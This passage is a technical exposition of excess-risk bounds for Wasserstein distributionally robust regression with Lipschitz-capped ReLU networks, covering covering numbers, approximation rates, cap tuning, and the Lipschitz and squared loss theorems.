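Now suppose an opponent can move inputs, but not responses, within an order-1 Wasserstein radius of δ = 0.01. The opponent does best by moving every input within 0.1 of the peak onto the peak. This uses exactly the allowed transport cost, since 20% of the mass travels 0.05 on average. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.2, compared with zero for the target. Making the spike narrower lowers the nominal risk towards zero but leaves the worst-case risk at 0.2.

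Such spikes can be ignored in ordinary regression theory because they hardly affect the expected loss. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard convergence results for neural networks place no limit on the slope. In a network with K = 10, a spike of height 1 must extend at least 0.1 to each side, so its nominal risk is at least 0.1, and a sample of moderate size would reveal it.

The robust estimator has some protection even without the cap. Its training objective takes the worst case over distributions near the sample, including ones that move training points onto the spike, so it already penalises the spike. The cap is needed mainly for the proof by Liu and colleagues, which uses a single steepness bound for all networks in the class. Without a cap, that bound is infinite.

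### Counting the networks in the class

Estimation error depends on how many essentially different functions the class contains. The covering number N(u) is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class lies within u of one of them at every input. Estimation error shrinks roughly like the square root of log N(u)/n. For inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove

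log N(u) ≲ W²L·log(1 + KL/u),

where ≲ means "at most a constant times".

The proof first rescales the weights. Since σ(c·x) = c·σ(x) for every positive c, dividing one layer's weights by c and multiplying a later layer's weights by c leaves the function unchanged. For example, 3·σ(2x + 1) equals 9·σ(2x/3 + 1/3). Jiao and colleagues show that this rescaling can reduce the norm of every hidden layer to at most 1 and leave the last layer with a norm of at most K.

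After rescaling, the inputs to each layer also lie between −1 and 1. Changing a hidden layer's weights by at most r in norm changes its output by at most r. A hidden layer has at most W(W + 1) weights and biases, so (2/r + 1)^(W(W+1)) matrices are enough to come within r of every permitted one.

The errors then add up. Each hidden layer has norm at most 1, so it does not enlarge the error from earlier layers, and it adds at most r of its own. After L hidden layers the error is at most L·r. The last layer multiplies it by at most K and adds an error ν from its own replacement, for a total of K·L·r + ν. With r = u/(2KL) and ν = u/2 the total is u, and counting the combinations gives

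log N(u) ≤ W(W + 1)L·log(1 + 4KL/u) + W²·log(1 + 4K/u).

With W = 100, L = 6, K = 10 and u = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 532,000. Raising the Lipschitz cap K to 1,000 increases it by only 61%, to about 857,000, while doubling the width W to 200 almost quadruples it.

Liu and colleagues compare their result with a bound based on the pseudo-dimension, the largest number of inputs at which functions of the class can lie above or below given thresholds in every combination. That bound on log N(u) is of order W²L²·log(W²L)·log(n/u) and does not involve K. Apart from the last logarithm in each, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about L·log(W²L), which is about 66 for the network above. This factor matters less for the rate in n, because the approximation theorem below uses a fixed depth, so both bounds grow like W² up to logarithms.

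The pseudo-dimension also controls how many functions one can tell apart on n sample points, whereas the bound of Liu and colleagues controls the distance at every input. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that without a limit on the weights the covering number at every input is infinite, even after clipping. A clipped network can jump from −1 to 1 almost vertically at any location t, and two such networks with different t differ by nearly 2 somewhere between the jumps, so no finite set of functions comes close to all of them. With slope at most K, shifting a ramp by s changes its value by at most K·s, so about K/u locations suffice to come within u of every ramp, which is where the logarithm of K/u comes from.

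### What a capped network can approximate

Jiao and colleagues bound the approximation error for the α-smooth functions on the unit cube whose derivatives are at most 1 in size. For any K ≥ 1, if

W ≥ c·K^((2d+α)/(2d+2)) and L ≥ 2⌈log₂(d + r)⌉ + 2,

then for every such function some network in NN(W, L, K) differs from it by at most a constant times

K^(−α/(d+1))

at every input. Here r is the whole number from the definition of Hölder smoothness (1 for α = 2), and c depends only on d and α.

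The exponents follow from the construction, which divides the cube into a grid with N steps per side and replaces the target around each of the (N + 1)^d grid points with its Taylor polynomial of degree r. It then blends the polynomials using tent-shaped weights that vanish beyond the neighbouring grid points. The result differs from the target by about N^(−α).

The network must then reproduce the tents and the polynomials. The tents are easy because they are piecewise linear, but the polynomials require multiplication. Jiao and colleagues reduce multiplication to squaring by writing xy as a combination of the squares of x, y and x + y. To approximate x² on [0, 1], they average k ReLU units with evenly spaced kinks. The error is at most 1/(2k²), and the norm product is 3 for every k.

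Each tent has slope N, and the final sum runs over (N + 1)^d grid points, so the norm product is of order N·N^d = N^(d+1). With K of this order, an error of N^(−α) is K^(−α/(d+1)). To make the squaring error as small as N^(−α), k must be about N^(α/2). The width is then about N^(d+α/2), which gives the exponent in the condition on W.

For d = 2 and α = 2, the width must grow in proportion to K and the error falls like K^(−2/3). The table sets all constants to 1.

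| Cap K | Width W | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0022 |

Reducing the error tenfold takes a cap about 32 times as large. The true constants are enormous. For d = 2 and α = 2, the explicit version of the theorem guarantees an error of

8·(1/N² + 36/k²)

with K = 1,119,744·N(N + 1)² and W = 72·(N + 1)²·k. An error below 0.1 requires, for instance, N = 13 and k = 78, which means K of about 2.9 billion and a width of about 1.1 million. Simply predicting zero has an error of at most 1. The theorem is useful for how the error scales, and it does not indicate what K a practical network needs.

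Without a cap on κ, the error falls much faster. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) proves a rate of W^(−2α/d)·L^(−2α/d), up to logarithmic factors in the network's size. For d = 2 and α = 2 at fixed depth, this is W^(−2), compared with W^(−2/3) in the table. Limiting each weight separately can still leave κ very large. A row of 100 weights of size 1 has norm 100, and six matrices with such rows have a norm product of 10^12. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* proves its optimal rate under this weaker limit on individual weights.

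Jiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If d > 2α, then for some α-smooth function every network in NN(W, L, K) has an error of at least a constant times

(K·√L)^(−2α/(d−2α)),

however large W is. The proof places a small bump of height about N^(−α), pointing up or down, in each of N^d cells. This gives at least 2^(N^d/4) functions that differ clearly from one another. A class with cap K and depth L can contain only about exp(C·K²L·N^(2α)) functions that differ by this much on the grid, for some constant C. If it approximates all the bumpy functions, N^(d−2α) can therefore be at most of order K²L. When d ≤ 2α, this inequality leads to no contradiction, so the argument yields no lower bound for the case in the table.

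The upper and lower bounds on the approximation error are far apart. For d = 10 and α = 2, the cap must grow by a factor of 45 to halve the upper bound, but only by a factor of 2.8 to halve the lower bound at fixed depth. Jiao and colleagues leave this gap open but suggest that bit extraction, a technique behind the best rates for networks without a cap, might help because it avoids the sum over all grid points, which produces the factor N^d in the norm product.

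*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) gives newer bounds for the same class and finds that very smooth targets allow narrow networks.

### Complexity that does not depend on width

The covering bound grows with W², which suggests that a network with more weights than observations cannot generalise. Another way to measure complexity leaves out width altogether. The Rademacher complexity of a class is the average, over random signs ξ_i = ±1, of the largest value of

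(1/n)·Σ ξ_i·g(x_i)

that a function g in the class can reach. It is large if the class can fit pure noise. For inputs between −1 and 1, Jiao and colleagues use a bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir,

K·√(2(L + 2 + log(d + 1))) / √n.

With K = 10, L = 6 and d = 2, this is about 43/√n, or 0.43 for 10,000 observations, whether the width is 100 or a million. However, it is proportional to K. Without clipping, this is unavoidable, because even the linear functions in the class have a complexity of at least K/(2√2·√n). The covering approach has a logarithm of K instead because clipping keeps the outputs of a steep network from growing with K.

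Jiao and colleagues use the norm-based bound for ordinary regression and obtain a convergence rate that holds for any width above the minimum. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) follows the same approach because, in earlier analyses, the network with the optimal rate has fewer weights than there are observations. A hard cap may be difficult to impose in training, so Jiao and colleagues also study a penalty proportional to κ, which achieves the same rate as the cap for data without noise.

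Liu and colleagues count parameters instead, so their bound limits the width from above as well as from below, and they let both W and K grow as powers of n. Their bound on estimation error is about W/√n at fixed depth, up to logarithms, while the norm-based bound would be about K/√n. At the smallest width the approximation theorem permits, W is of larger order than K exactly when α > 2. The norm-based bound would therefore be better for smoother targets (α > 2), and parameter counting for rougher ones. This comparison is an inference from the two results.

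In the robust problem the adversary changes the loss function, so for order ∞ the relevant quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the losses after each point has moved to the worst position within distance δ. According to Chu, earlier bounds on this adversarial complexity grow with the network's depth and width. Chu shows that the gap between adversarial and ordinary complexity can be bounded independently of both.

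### Does the cap have to grow?

A target with bounded derivatives has a fixed slope, yet the approximation theorem lets K grow without limit as the error shrinks. At fixed depth and with d > 2α this growth is necessary for the norm product, by the lower bound. It is not always necessary in low dimension. Let d = 1 and α = 2, so that f, f′ and f″ are all at most 1 in size. For x between 0 and 1,

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)·x + ∫₀¹ f″(b)·σ(x − b) db.

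Replacing the integral with a sum gives a network with one hidden layer and a norm product of at most 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, however many terms the sum has. The general theorem gives only an error bound of order 1/K, so it is not sharp in this case.

A network's slope can stay bounded even when its norm product does not. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) shows that networks no steeper than the target can approximate it to any accuracy. The proof smooths the target slightly, then approximates both the smoothed function and its first partial derivatives, so the network cannot be much steeper than the target.

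*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) constructs a network that approximates a one-dimensional target by connecting points on its graph with straight lines. If the target has slope at most S and is constant outside the interval from −R to R, the network also has slope at most S, is accurate to within ε, and has at most 3RS/ε units, each with an output weight of at most 2S. With R = S = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output weights could sum to as much as 600, but the network's slope is at most 1.

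Depth can widen the difference between a network's norm product and its actual slope. Yarotsky's deep network for approximating x², which Jiao and colleagues discuss, composes a sawtooth function with itself k times. At k = 10, the network has a width of 21, a depth of 20 and an error of about 0.00000024. Jiao and colleagues calculate a norm product of about 627 for it, although its slope stays below 2. Their own network with one hidden layer needs about 1,450 units for the same accuracy and has a norm product of 3.

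The general construction of Jiao and colleagues has the same property. Each of its pieces has slope of order N, and at most 2^d grid points contribute at almost every input, so the slope of the whole network is at most of order N. The norm product is of order N^(d+1) because it includes the pieces at all (N + 1)^d grid points, even those that are zero at that input. The slope is therefore at most of order K^(1/(d+1)). With constants set to 1, a cap of K = 1,000 gives a slope of at most 10 when d = 2, and a cap of 2,048 gives a slope of at most 2 when d = 10. This slope bound is an inference from the construction, and it suggests that much of the radius term δ·K comes from the proof's use of the norm product to measure steepness.

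Several papers bound approximation error while also controlling the slope. *Error analysis for deep neural network approximations of parametric hyperbolic conservation laws* (2022) approximates twice differentiable functions of one variable so that both the error and its slope are small, with weights that stay bounded as accuracy improves. *Characteristic Learning for Provable One Step Generation* (2024) builds a piecewise linear approximation, reproduces it exactly with a deep network and then bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations* (2026) measures the error in the function and its first derivatives for networks with a limited path norm, which is the sum, over all paths through the network, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. For deep networks, its error bound decreases as a power of the path norm and does not depend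 on width or depth.

These results suggest a different network class for robust regression, one that limits the true Lipschitz constant to S, slightly above that of the target, and separately limits the norm product to a much larger K. The covering bound would still apply and would depend on K only logarithmically. The radius term would be δ·Lip(ℓ)·(S + 1), which does not grow with the network. This too is an inference, and it requires an approximation rate for networks that satisfy both limits. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) studies the closely related question of whether deep networks with a bounded norm product can approximate at the optimal rate.

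Limiting a network's true Lipschitz constant during training is harder than proving that a suitable network exists. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) constructs networks whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as the error shrinks, but notes that a trained network need not have this property. Training would have to impose the limit, and the exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute. Chu notes that it is often estimated layer by layer, most simply by the product of the layers' norms.

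## The bound for Lipschitz losses, step by step

For networks in NN(W, L, K), the worst-case risk exceeds the nominal risk by at most δ·Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1). The logarithm of the covering number grows like W²L, up to a logarithmic factor, and the approximation error falls like K^(−α/(d+1)). Liu and colleagues use these three facts to bound the excess worst-case risk of the robust estimator f̂.

### The theorem

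The loss must have a finite Lipschitz constant Lip(ℓ). This excludes the squared loss even if the data are bounded, because the worst-case distribution may extend beyond the data's original range.

The response Y must have light tails, meaning that the mean of exp(σ_Y·|Y|) is finite for some σ_Y > 0. Bounded responses meet this condition, and so do bounded targets with Gaussian noise. Log-normal noise does not meet it, because its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

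The inputs lie in the unit cube. The competitors are α-smooth functions with α ≥ 1 whose values and derivatives are at most 1 in absolute value. The networks must have at least the width and depth that the approximation theorem of Jiao and colleagues requires, and clipping keeps their outputs between −M and M, with M of order log n. The estimator f̂ must be an exact minimiser of the worst-case risk around the sample. In practice, training only comes near this minimum, and the theorem does not account for the difference.

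Under these conditions, for every radius δ > 0 and every order k ≥ 1, the excess worst-case risk of f̂, averaged over random samples, satisfies

excess ≲ √(W²L·log(KL)/n)·log n + K^(−α/(d+1)) + δK.

The benchmark is the smallest worst-case risk that any α-smooth function or any network in the class attains. The constant hidden in ≲ depends on d, α, the loss and the tails of Y, but not on n, δ, k or the network's size.

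The estimation term grows with the width W and shrinks with n. The approximation term shrinks as the Lipschitz cap K rises. The radius term, δK, grows with K and does not depend on n, and the order k does not appear in the bound.

### Passing through the nominal risk

Let f* be the α-smooth function with the smallest worst-case risk. In general f* differs from the true regression function f0, just as the best line under a large radius was flatter than the true line in the example Y = X. The approximation theorem still applies to f* because it holds for every α-smooth function, so we can choose a network g close to f*.

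As before, f̂ does at least as well as g on the training objective, so

R_{P,k}(f̂;δ) − R_{P,k}(f*;δ) ≤ 2Δ + [ R_{P,k}(g;δ) − R_{P,k}(f*;δ) ],

where Δ is again the largest difference, over the class, between the worst-case risks around P and P_n. If the best competitor is itself a network, g can be that network and the bracket disappears.

Both parts of this bound still contain worst-case risks, which are awkward to handle. The opponent may move inputs out of the unit cube, where the approximation theorem guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues get around this by replacing each worst-case risk with a nominal risk. Write C = Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1). For every network f in the class,

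R_P(f) ≤ R_{P,k}(f;δ) ≤ R_P(f) + δC,

and the same holds with P_n in place of P. Subtracting one pair of inequalities from the other gives

|R_{P,k}(f;δ) − R_{P_n,k}(f;δ)| ≤ |R_P(f) − R_{P_n}(f)| + δC.

For the bracket, the proof uses the upper inequality for g and the lower one for f*:

R_{P,k}(g;δ) − R_{P,k}(f*;δ) ≤ R_P(g) − R_P(f*) + δC.

Now let D_n be the largest value of |R_P(f) − R_{P_n}(f)| over the class, and let A_K be the largest difference between g and f* on the unit cube. A change in the prediction changes the loss by at most Lip(ℓ) times as much, so R_P(g) − R_P(f*) is at most Lip(ℓ)·A_K. Together,

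excess ≤ 2·D_n + Lip(ℓ)·A_K + 3δ·Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1).

Two of the three multiples of δC come from comparing P with P_n, and one comes from comparing g with f*. Neither D_n nor A_K involves δ or k, and both also appear in the analysis of ordinary regression. The whole radius term therefore arises because the proof goes through the nominal risk.

The added term δC can be much larger than necessary. For linear functions with the absolute loss on an unbounded space, the gap between worst-case and nominal risk is δ times a number that depends only on the slope. The gap is therefore the same around P as around P_n, and the worst-case risks differ by exactly as much as the nominal risks do. Comparing the worst-case risks through the nominal risks still adds δC, because it bounds one gap below by zero and the other above by δC. For networks the two gaps need not be equal, but the full δC is necessary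 only if one gap is zero and the other is δC. Proofs that compare the two worst-case risks directly, through the dual variable, can avoid this term.

### Bounding the estimation error

D_n measures the largest gap between sample averages and true means over all networks in the class. Standard tools for bounding this gap require bounded losses, and Y may be unbounded. Liu and colleagues therefore truncate Y at a level β ≥ M. This changes the loss by at most Lip(ℓ) times the amount by which |Y| exceeds β.

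The tail condition makes this part tiny. Wherever |Y| > β, the factor exp(σ_Y(|Y| − β)/2) is at least 1, so multiplying by it only enlarges the mean. Since x ≤ exp(x) for x = σ_Y|Y|/2,

E[ |Y|; |Y| > β ] ≤ (2/σ_Y)·E[exp(σ_Y|Y|)]·exp(−σ_Yβ/2).

With β = (2/σ_Y)·log n, the last factor equals 1/n. Suppose σ_Y = 1, the mean of exp(|Y|) is 10 and n is a million. The truncation level β is then about 28, and truncating in both the population and the sample adds an error of at most 0.00004 under the absolute loss.

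The next step compares the truncated losses with random noise. On average over samples, the largest deviation over a class is at most twice its Rademacher complexity, which Dudley's entropy integral bounds in turn. For functions of size at most B,

complexity ≤ min over η ≥ 0 of { 4η + 12·∫_η^B √(log N(u)/n) du }.

The integral comes from approximating each function in stages, using finer and finer covers. A correction at scale u has size about u, and the largest of N random averages of terms that size is about u·√(log N/n). Summing these contributions over all scales gives the integral.

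Two networks that differ by s have losses that differ by at most Lip(ℓ)·s, so log N(u) for the losses is at most of order W²L·log(1 + KL/u). This bound grows only logarithmically as u shrinks, so the integral is finite even when it starts from η = 0, and it comes to a constant times B·√(W²L·log(KL)/n). Truncation makes B of order log n, which gives the theorem its extra factor of log n.

For Lipschitz losses, the tail condition seems stronger than necessary. Subtracting ℓ(−Y), the loss from predicting zero, from every loss shifts the risk of every function by the same amount, and the shift cancels when the proof compares f̂ with g. The remaining loss is at most Lip(ℓ)·M in size, however large Y is, so a finite mean of |Y| would be enough. The smooth competitors never exceed 1, so clipping at M = 1 would also be enough and would remove one factor of log n from the estimation term. Both points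 are inferences from the proof and do not appear in the theorem.

### Approximation on the cube and the order k

Nominal risks involve only the data, so the proof needs g to be close to f* only on the unit cube. There the theorem of Jiao and colleagues gives A_K ≲ K^(−α/(d+1)). Clipping at M does not increase this error, because |f*| ≤ 1 ≤ M.

Liu and colleagues first carry out these steps for k = 1. For larger k they use the fact that the ball of order k sits inside the ball of order 1, so

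R_P(f) ≤ R_{P,k}(f;δ) ≤ R_{P,1}(f;δ) ≤ R_P(f) + δC.

This chain is all that the proof needs to know about k, and so the bound is the same for every order.

The estimator and the opponent still depend on the order. In the earlier example of a loss that is ten times as steep at 1% of the data, the first-order gap at order ∞ is about a ninth of the gap at order 1, but the bound from the nesting argument equals the larger gap at both orders. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the order is unimportant, because its bound can be accurate at order 1 but is often loose above it. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with limits on their second derivatives might achieve better rates, because the gap then depends on average slopes, but they add that little is known about how well such networks approximate smooth functions.

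### Choosing the Lipschitz cap

The estimation term grows with W, so the best width is the smallest one that the approximation theorem permits. With W of order K^((2d+α)/(2d+2)) and a fixed depth, the bound becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

K^((2d+α)/(2d+2))/√n + K^(−α/(d+1)) + δK.

Liu and colleagues choose K to balance the estimation and approximation terms. Setting the two equal gives

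K^((2d+3α)/(2d+2)) = √n, so K = n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)).

Both terms are then n^(−α/(2d+3α)), and the full bound is

excess ≲ (log n)^(3/2)·n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)).

The radius does not affect the rate as long as δK is no larger than the other terms, which means

δ ≤ n^(−(α+d+1)/(2d+3α)).

Above this threshold radius, the radius term dominates. Once δ reaches n^(−(d+1)/(2d+3α)), the radius term reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees convergence.

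The threshold equals n^(−1/2) exactly when α = 2, in every dimension. The reason lies in the shape of the network. The radius term δK overtakes the estimation term W/√n when

δ = (W/K)/√n.

At α = 2 the smallest permitted width W grows in proportion to K. For rougher targets it grows more slowly than K, and the threshold lies below n^(−1/2). For smoother targets the threshold lies above n^(−1/2). The table gives the values for d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

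| Smoothness α | Cap K | Width W | Rate | Threshold radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 | 139 | 0.139 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 63 | 63 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.0024 |

This dependence on α comes from counting parameters. The detour reduces the estimation error to that of ordinary regression, so one may insert any complexity bound known there. The norm-based bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is of order K/√n at fixed depth. With it, the sum becomes

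K^(−α/(d+1)) + K·(δ + 1/√n),

and a radius up to n^(−1/2) is harmless at every smoothness. This variant is an inference and does not appear in the work of Liu and colleagues.

The logarithmic factors are large at realistic sample sizes. For d = 2 and α = 2 the minimum depth is 6. With K = W = 63 and a million observations, these factors raise the estimation term from 0.063 to about 5.2. A bound of 5.2 is useless, because under the absolute loss the function that always predicts zero has an excess of at most 1 + δ over the smooth competitors. With this choice of K, the estimation term drops below 1 only for samples of more than 10^11 observations. Capping K at 4 gives a better bound for a million observations, with an estimation term of 0.24 and an approximation term of 0.40. The exponents describe very large samples, and the enormous constants from the approximation theorem would further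 increase the sample size needed for a useful bound.

### Matching the cap to the radius

Liu and colleagues choose K from the sample size alone, which suits small radii. Above the threshold, this choice makes the bound larger than necessary, because a smaller K would shrink the dominant term. Their theorem holds for every K, so one can instead choose K to minimise the bound for a given δ. The calculation below is an inference from the theorem.

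Above the threshold, the terms to balance are the approximation term and the radius term:

K^(−α/(d+1)) = δK, so K = δ^(−(d+1)/(d+1+α)).

Both terms then equal δ^(α/(d+1+α)). The new K is smaller than the one chosen from n, so the estimation term is smaller too. Using whichever cap is lower gives a bound that is, up to constants and logarithms, the larger of

n^(−α/(2d+3α)) and δ^(α/(d+1+α)).

The two caps are equal at the threshold radius. Above it, a larger radius requires a lower cap, which also lowers the minimum permitted width. The width itself need not shrink as much as this minimum, because the estimation term can grow somewhat without dominating the bound.

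With the re-tuned cap, the bound vanishes whenever δ tends to zero, however slowly. The bound stops converging for δ above n^(−(d+1)/(2d+3α)) because K is held at the value chosen from n. For example, let d = 2, α = 2 and δ = n^(−1/5). Choosing the cap from n makes the radius term grow like n^(1/10), while choosing it from δ makes the bound fall, though very slowly, like n^(−0.08).

For d = 2, α = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the cap chosen from n is K = 63. At δ = 0.01, the radius term δK is then 0.63, ten times the rate of 0.063. Re-tuning the cap to K = 16 lowers the radius term and raises the approximation term, so that both are 0.16. The table sums all three terms, again without constants and logarithms.

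| Radius δ | Cap from n | Sum of terms | Cap from δ | Sum of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 63 | 0.13 | 63 (unchanged) | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 | 63 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 0.76 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.80 |

At δ = 0.01 and K = 16, the estimation term is only 0.016, so more data would hardly improve the bound. If the radius must stay fixed to cover contamination or a population shift, the bound levels off near δ^(α/(d+1+α)), which is much larger than δ. For δ = 0.01 and α = 2, this level is 0.16 in two dimensions and 0.49 in ten. Smoother targets lower the level, for example to 0.07 at α = 4 in two dimensions.

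The true radius term has the factor 3·Lip(ℓ)·(K + 1) in place of K. Under the absolute loss at δ = 0.01, it is 1.92 with the cap chosen from n (K = 63) and 0.51 with the re-tuned cap (K = 16). At this radius, the radius term alone makes the bound useless with the first cap but not with the second.

### From the worst case to one distribution

An analyst may care about a particular distribution P′ in the ball, such as the clean population behind a contaminated sample. Liu and colleagues show that, for every function f,

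excess nominal risk under P′ ≤ excess worst-case risk + 4δ·Lip(ℓ).

The nominal risk of f under P′ is at most its worst-case risk, because P′ is in the ball. By the triangle inequality, every distribution in the ball is within 2δ of P′, so the worst-case risk of a smooth competitor exceeds its nominal risk under P′ by at most 2δ times the Lipschitz constant of its loss.

The constant 4 comes from bounding this slope by 2·Lip(ℓ), which would be valid if a competitor changed by at most s when each input coordinate changes by at most s. But partial derivatives of at most 1 allow a change of up to d·s, so a safe constant is 2(d + 1). The correction does not affect the rate, because the added term does not contain K and is therefore small next to δK under the tuned bound.

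### Ordinary training satisfies the same bound

Nothing in the radius term depends on robust training. To see this, suppose that the learner trains with radius τ while the analyst judges the result by the worst case over radius δ. Setting τ = δ gives the robust estimator, and τ = 0 gives ordinary training. Let f_τ be the network with the smallest R_{P_n,k}(f;τ), and let C, D_n, A_K, f* and g be as before. Then

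R_{P,k}(f_τ;δ) ≤ R_P(f_τ) + δC

≤ R_{P_n}(f_τ) + D_n + δC

≤ R_{P_n,k}(f_τ;τ) + D_n + δC

≤ R_{P_n,k}(g;τ) + D_n + δC

≤ R_{P_n}(g) + D_n + (δ + τ)C

≤ R_P(g) + 2·D_n + (δ + τ)C

≤ R_{P,k}(f*;δ) + Lip(ℓ)·A_K + 2·D_n + (δ + τ)C.

The chain uses only steps from the proof of Liu and colleagues, though they do not state it. It gives a radius term of 2δC for the robust estimator, slightly better than their 3δC, and δC for ordinary training. Under the absolute loss with δ = 0.01 and K = 16, these terms are 0.34 and 0.17, respectively.

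The training radius τ only adds to this bound, so the bound is smallest when τ is zero. The theorem gives no reason to prefer robust training to ordinary training over the same networks. The protection comes from the cap, which limits how much an opponent can gain against any network in the class, however the learner trained it.

Lee and Raginsky state the same relation for general classes of functions. If ordinary training returns a function whose loss has slope at most S, then its excess worst-case risk is at most its excess nominal risk plus δ·S. They consider this bound most useful when both the radius and the sample are small, and note that it does not vanish as n grows.

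Liu and colleagues' rate of n^(−α/(2d+3α)) is slower than the rate of n^(−α/(d+2α+1)) that Jiao and colleagues prove for ordinary regression with capped networks. The slowdown arises because the estimation term depends on the number of parameters, and because the approximation error enters the risk directly under a general Lipschitz loss, whereas its square enters under the squared loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the added model uncertainty, but setting δ = 0 in their proof leaves the rate unchanged.

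In some problems, robust training is clearly better than ordinary training even though their upper bounds are equal. Suppose there is one input variable, and every observation has X = 0 and Y = 0. The network K·σ(x) has zero loss on the sample, so ordinary training may return it. The opponent can then move every input to δ and every response to −δ, which raises the absolute loss from zero to δ·(K + 1). The minimum worst-case risk is δ, which the zero function attains, so ordinary training can have an excess of δK, and more data would not reduce it. Robust training always attains the minimum here, so its excess is zero. The example is extreme because X never varies. If the inputs were spread over the whole interval, the steep network would fit badly and ordinary training would not return it.

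A proof can show an advantage for robust training if it treats the two methods differently. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, study a tractable version of the robust method, which adds δ times an average gradient norm to the ordinary training objective. Their example is binary classification with sparse deep networks and the logistic loss, where the class of networks does not grow with n. For ordinary training, the excess worst-case risk is of order

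n^(−1/2) or δ, whichever is larger.

For their method it is of order

n^(−1/2)·δ^(1−k) or log(n)·δ^(1+κ), whichever is larger.

Here κ, at most 1, describes how smoothly the gradient of the loss varies, and the order k must exceed 1 + κ. The bound for the gradient penalty contains a higher power of δ than the bound for ordinary training, so it can be smaller. Kwon and colleagues find that it is smaller once δ is at least of order n^(−1/(2k)).

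The range is narrow in practice because log(n)·δ^(1+κ) must also stay below δ. With κ = 1, a million observations and constants set to 1, this requires δ < 0.072. At k = 2.1 the other condition requires δ > 0.037, so radii between 0.037 and 0.072 satisfy both. At δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 0.035 for the gradient penalty and 0.05 for ordinary training. At k = 3 the other condition requires δ > 0.1, so no radius satisfies both.

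The ranking reverses for the excess nominal risk. Ordinary training has a bound of order n^(−1/2), and the gradient-penalty method has one of order max(n^(−1/2), δ). These upper bounds cannot establish Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that robustness necessarily reduces accuracy.

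## Squared, Huber and quantile losses

The theorem for Lipschitz losses excludes the squared loss, the usual choice in regression, so Liu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for it. The Lipschitz theorem also bounds a risk, whereas an analyst often wants to know how far the fitted function lies from the true one. For the Huber and quantile losses, which are Lipschitz, Liu and colleagues convert the risk bound into a bound on that distance.

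### The bound for the squared loss

The squared loss is not Lipschitz, so its worst-case risk is infinite at orders below 2, both for networks and for the linear models discussed earlier. The theorem therefore requires k ≥ 2. Liu and colleagues explain that the variance must stay finite for every distribution in the ball.

The conditions on the tails of Y, the smoothness and the network size are the same as before. For every k ≥ 2 and δ > 0, the excess worst-case risk of the robust estimator, averaged over samples, satisfies

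excess ≲ √(W²L·log(KL)/n)·(log n)² + K^(−2α/(d+1)) + (δK + δ + δ²)·log n.

The proof clips the response inside the loss at a level β of order log n. Network outputs also lie between −β and β, so the clipped loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4β(K + 1). The proof then uses the nominal risk as an intermediate step, as before, which adds 12δβ(K + 1) to the bound.

Clipping must also change the expected loss only slightly under every distribution in the ball. If the opponent changes Y to Y + Δ, the part of the new response beyond β is at most 2|Δ| plus the part of Y beyond β. The tail condition makes the part of Y beyond β negligible. The radius controls the Δ term, because the mean of |Δ| is at most δ and the mean of Δ² is at most δ². The proof uses k ≥ 2 for the bound on Δ². Each replacement of the loss by its clipped version adds at most 8β(δ + δ²) to the excess-risk bound, up to the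 negligible tail, and the replacements together add 64β(δ + δ²).

The approximation error enters squared because of the exact split of the squared loss into distance and noise. Let f* again be the smooth function with the smallest worst-case risk. No function has a smaller nominal risk than f0, so for any network g

R_P(g) − R_P(f*) ≤ R_P(g) − R_P(f0) = E[(g(X) − f0(X))²].

The proof can therefore approximate f0 instead of f*, and an error of K^(−α/(d+1)) at every input adds only its square to the excess risk. This requires f0 itself to be α-smooth, which the theorem for Lipschitz losses did not need. If f0 were rougher, the risk difference between g and f* would contain a term proportional to g − f*, and the approximation error would again enter unsquared.

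Using the smallest permitted width and balancing the first two terms gives K = n^((d+1)/(2d+5α)) and

excess ≲ (log n)^(5/2)·n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) + δ·n^((d+1)/(2d+5α))·log n + δ²·log n.

Up to logarithms, the radius does not worsen the rate of the excess-risk bound if δ ≤ n^(−(d+2α+1)/(2d+5α)). The table compares the exponents with those for Lipschitz losses at α = 2. In the last column, constants are set to 1 and logarithms are ignored.

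| Inputs d | Loss | Cap K | Rate | Threshold radius | Rate at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lipschitz | n^0.30 | n^(−0.20) | n^(−0.5) | 0.063 |
| 2 | Squared | n^0.21 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.5) | 0.019 |
| 10 | Lipschitz | n^0.42 | n^(−0.08) | n^(−0.5) | 0.35 |
| 10 | Squared | n^0.37 | n^(−0.13) | n^(−0.5) | 0.16 |

The squared loss needs a smaller cap, because a given error at each input now adds less to the excess risk. A smaller cap lowers the radius term, but the rate it must stay below is also lower. At α = 2 the two effects cancel, and the threshold radius is n^(−1/2) in every dimension, as it was for Lipschitz losses.

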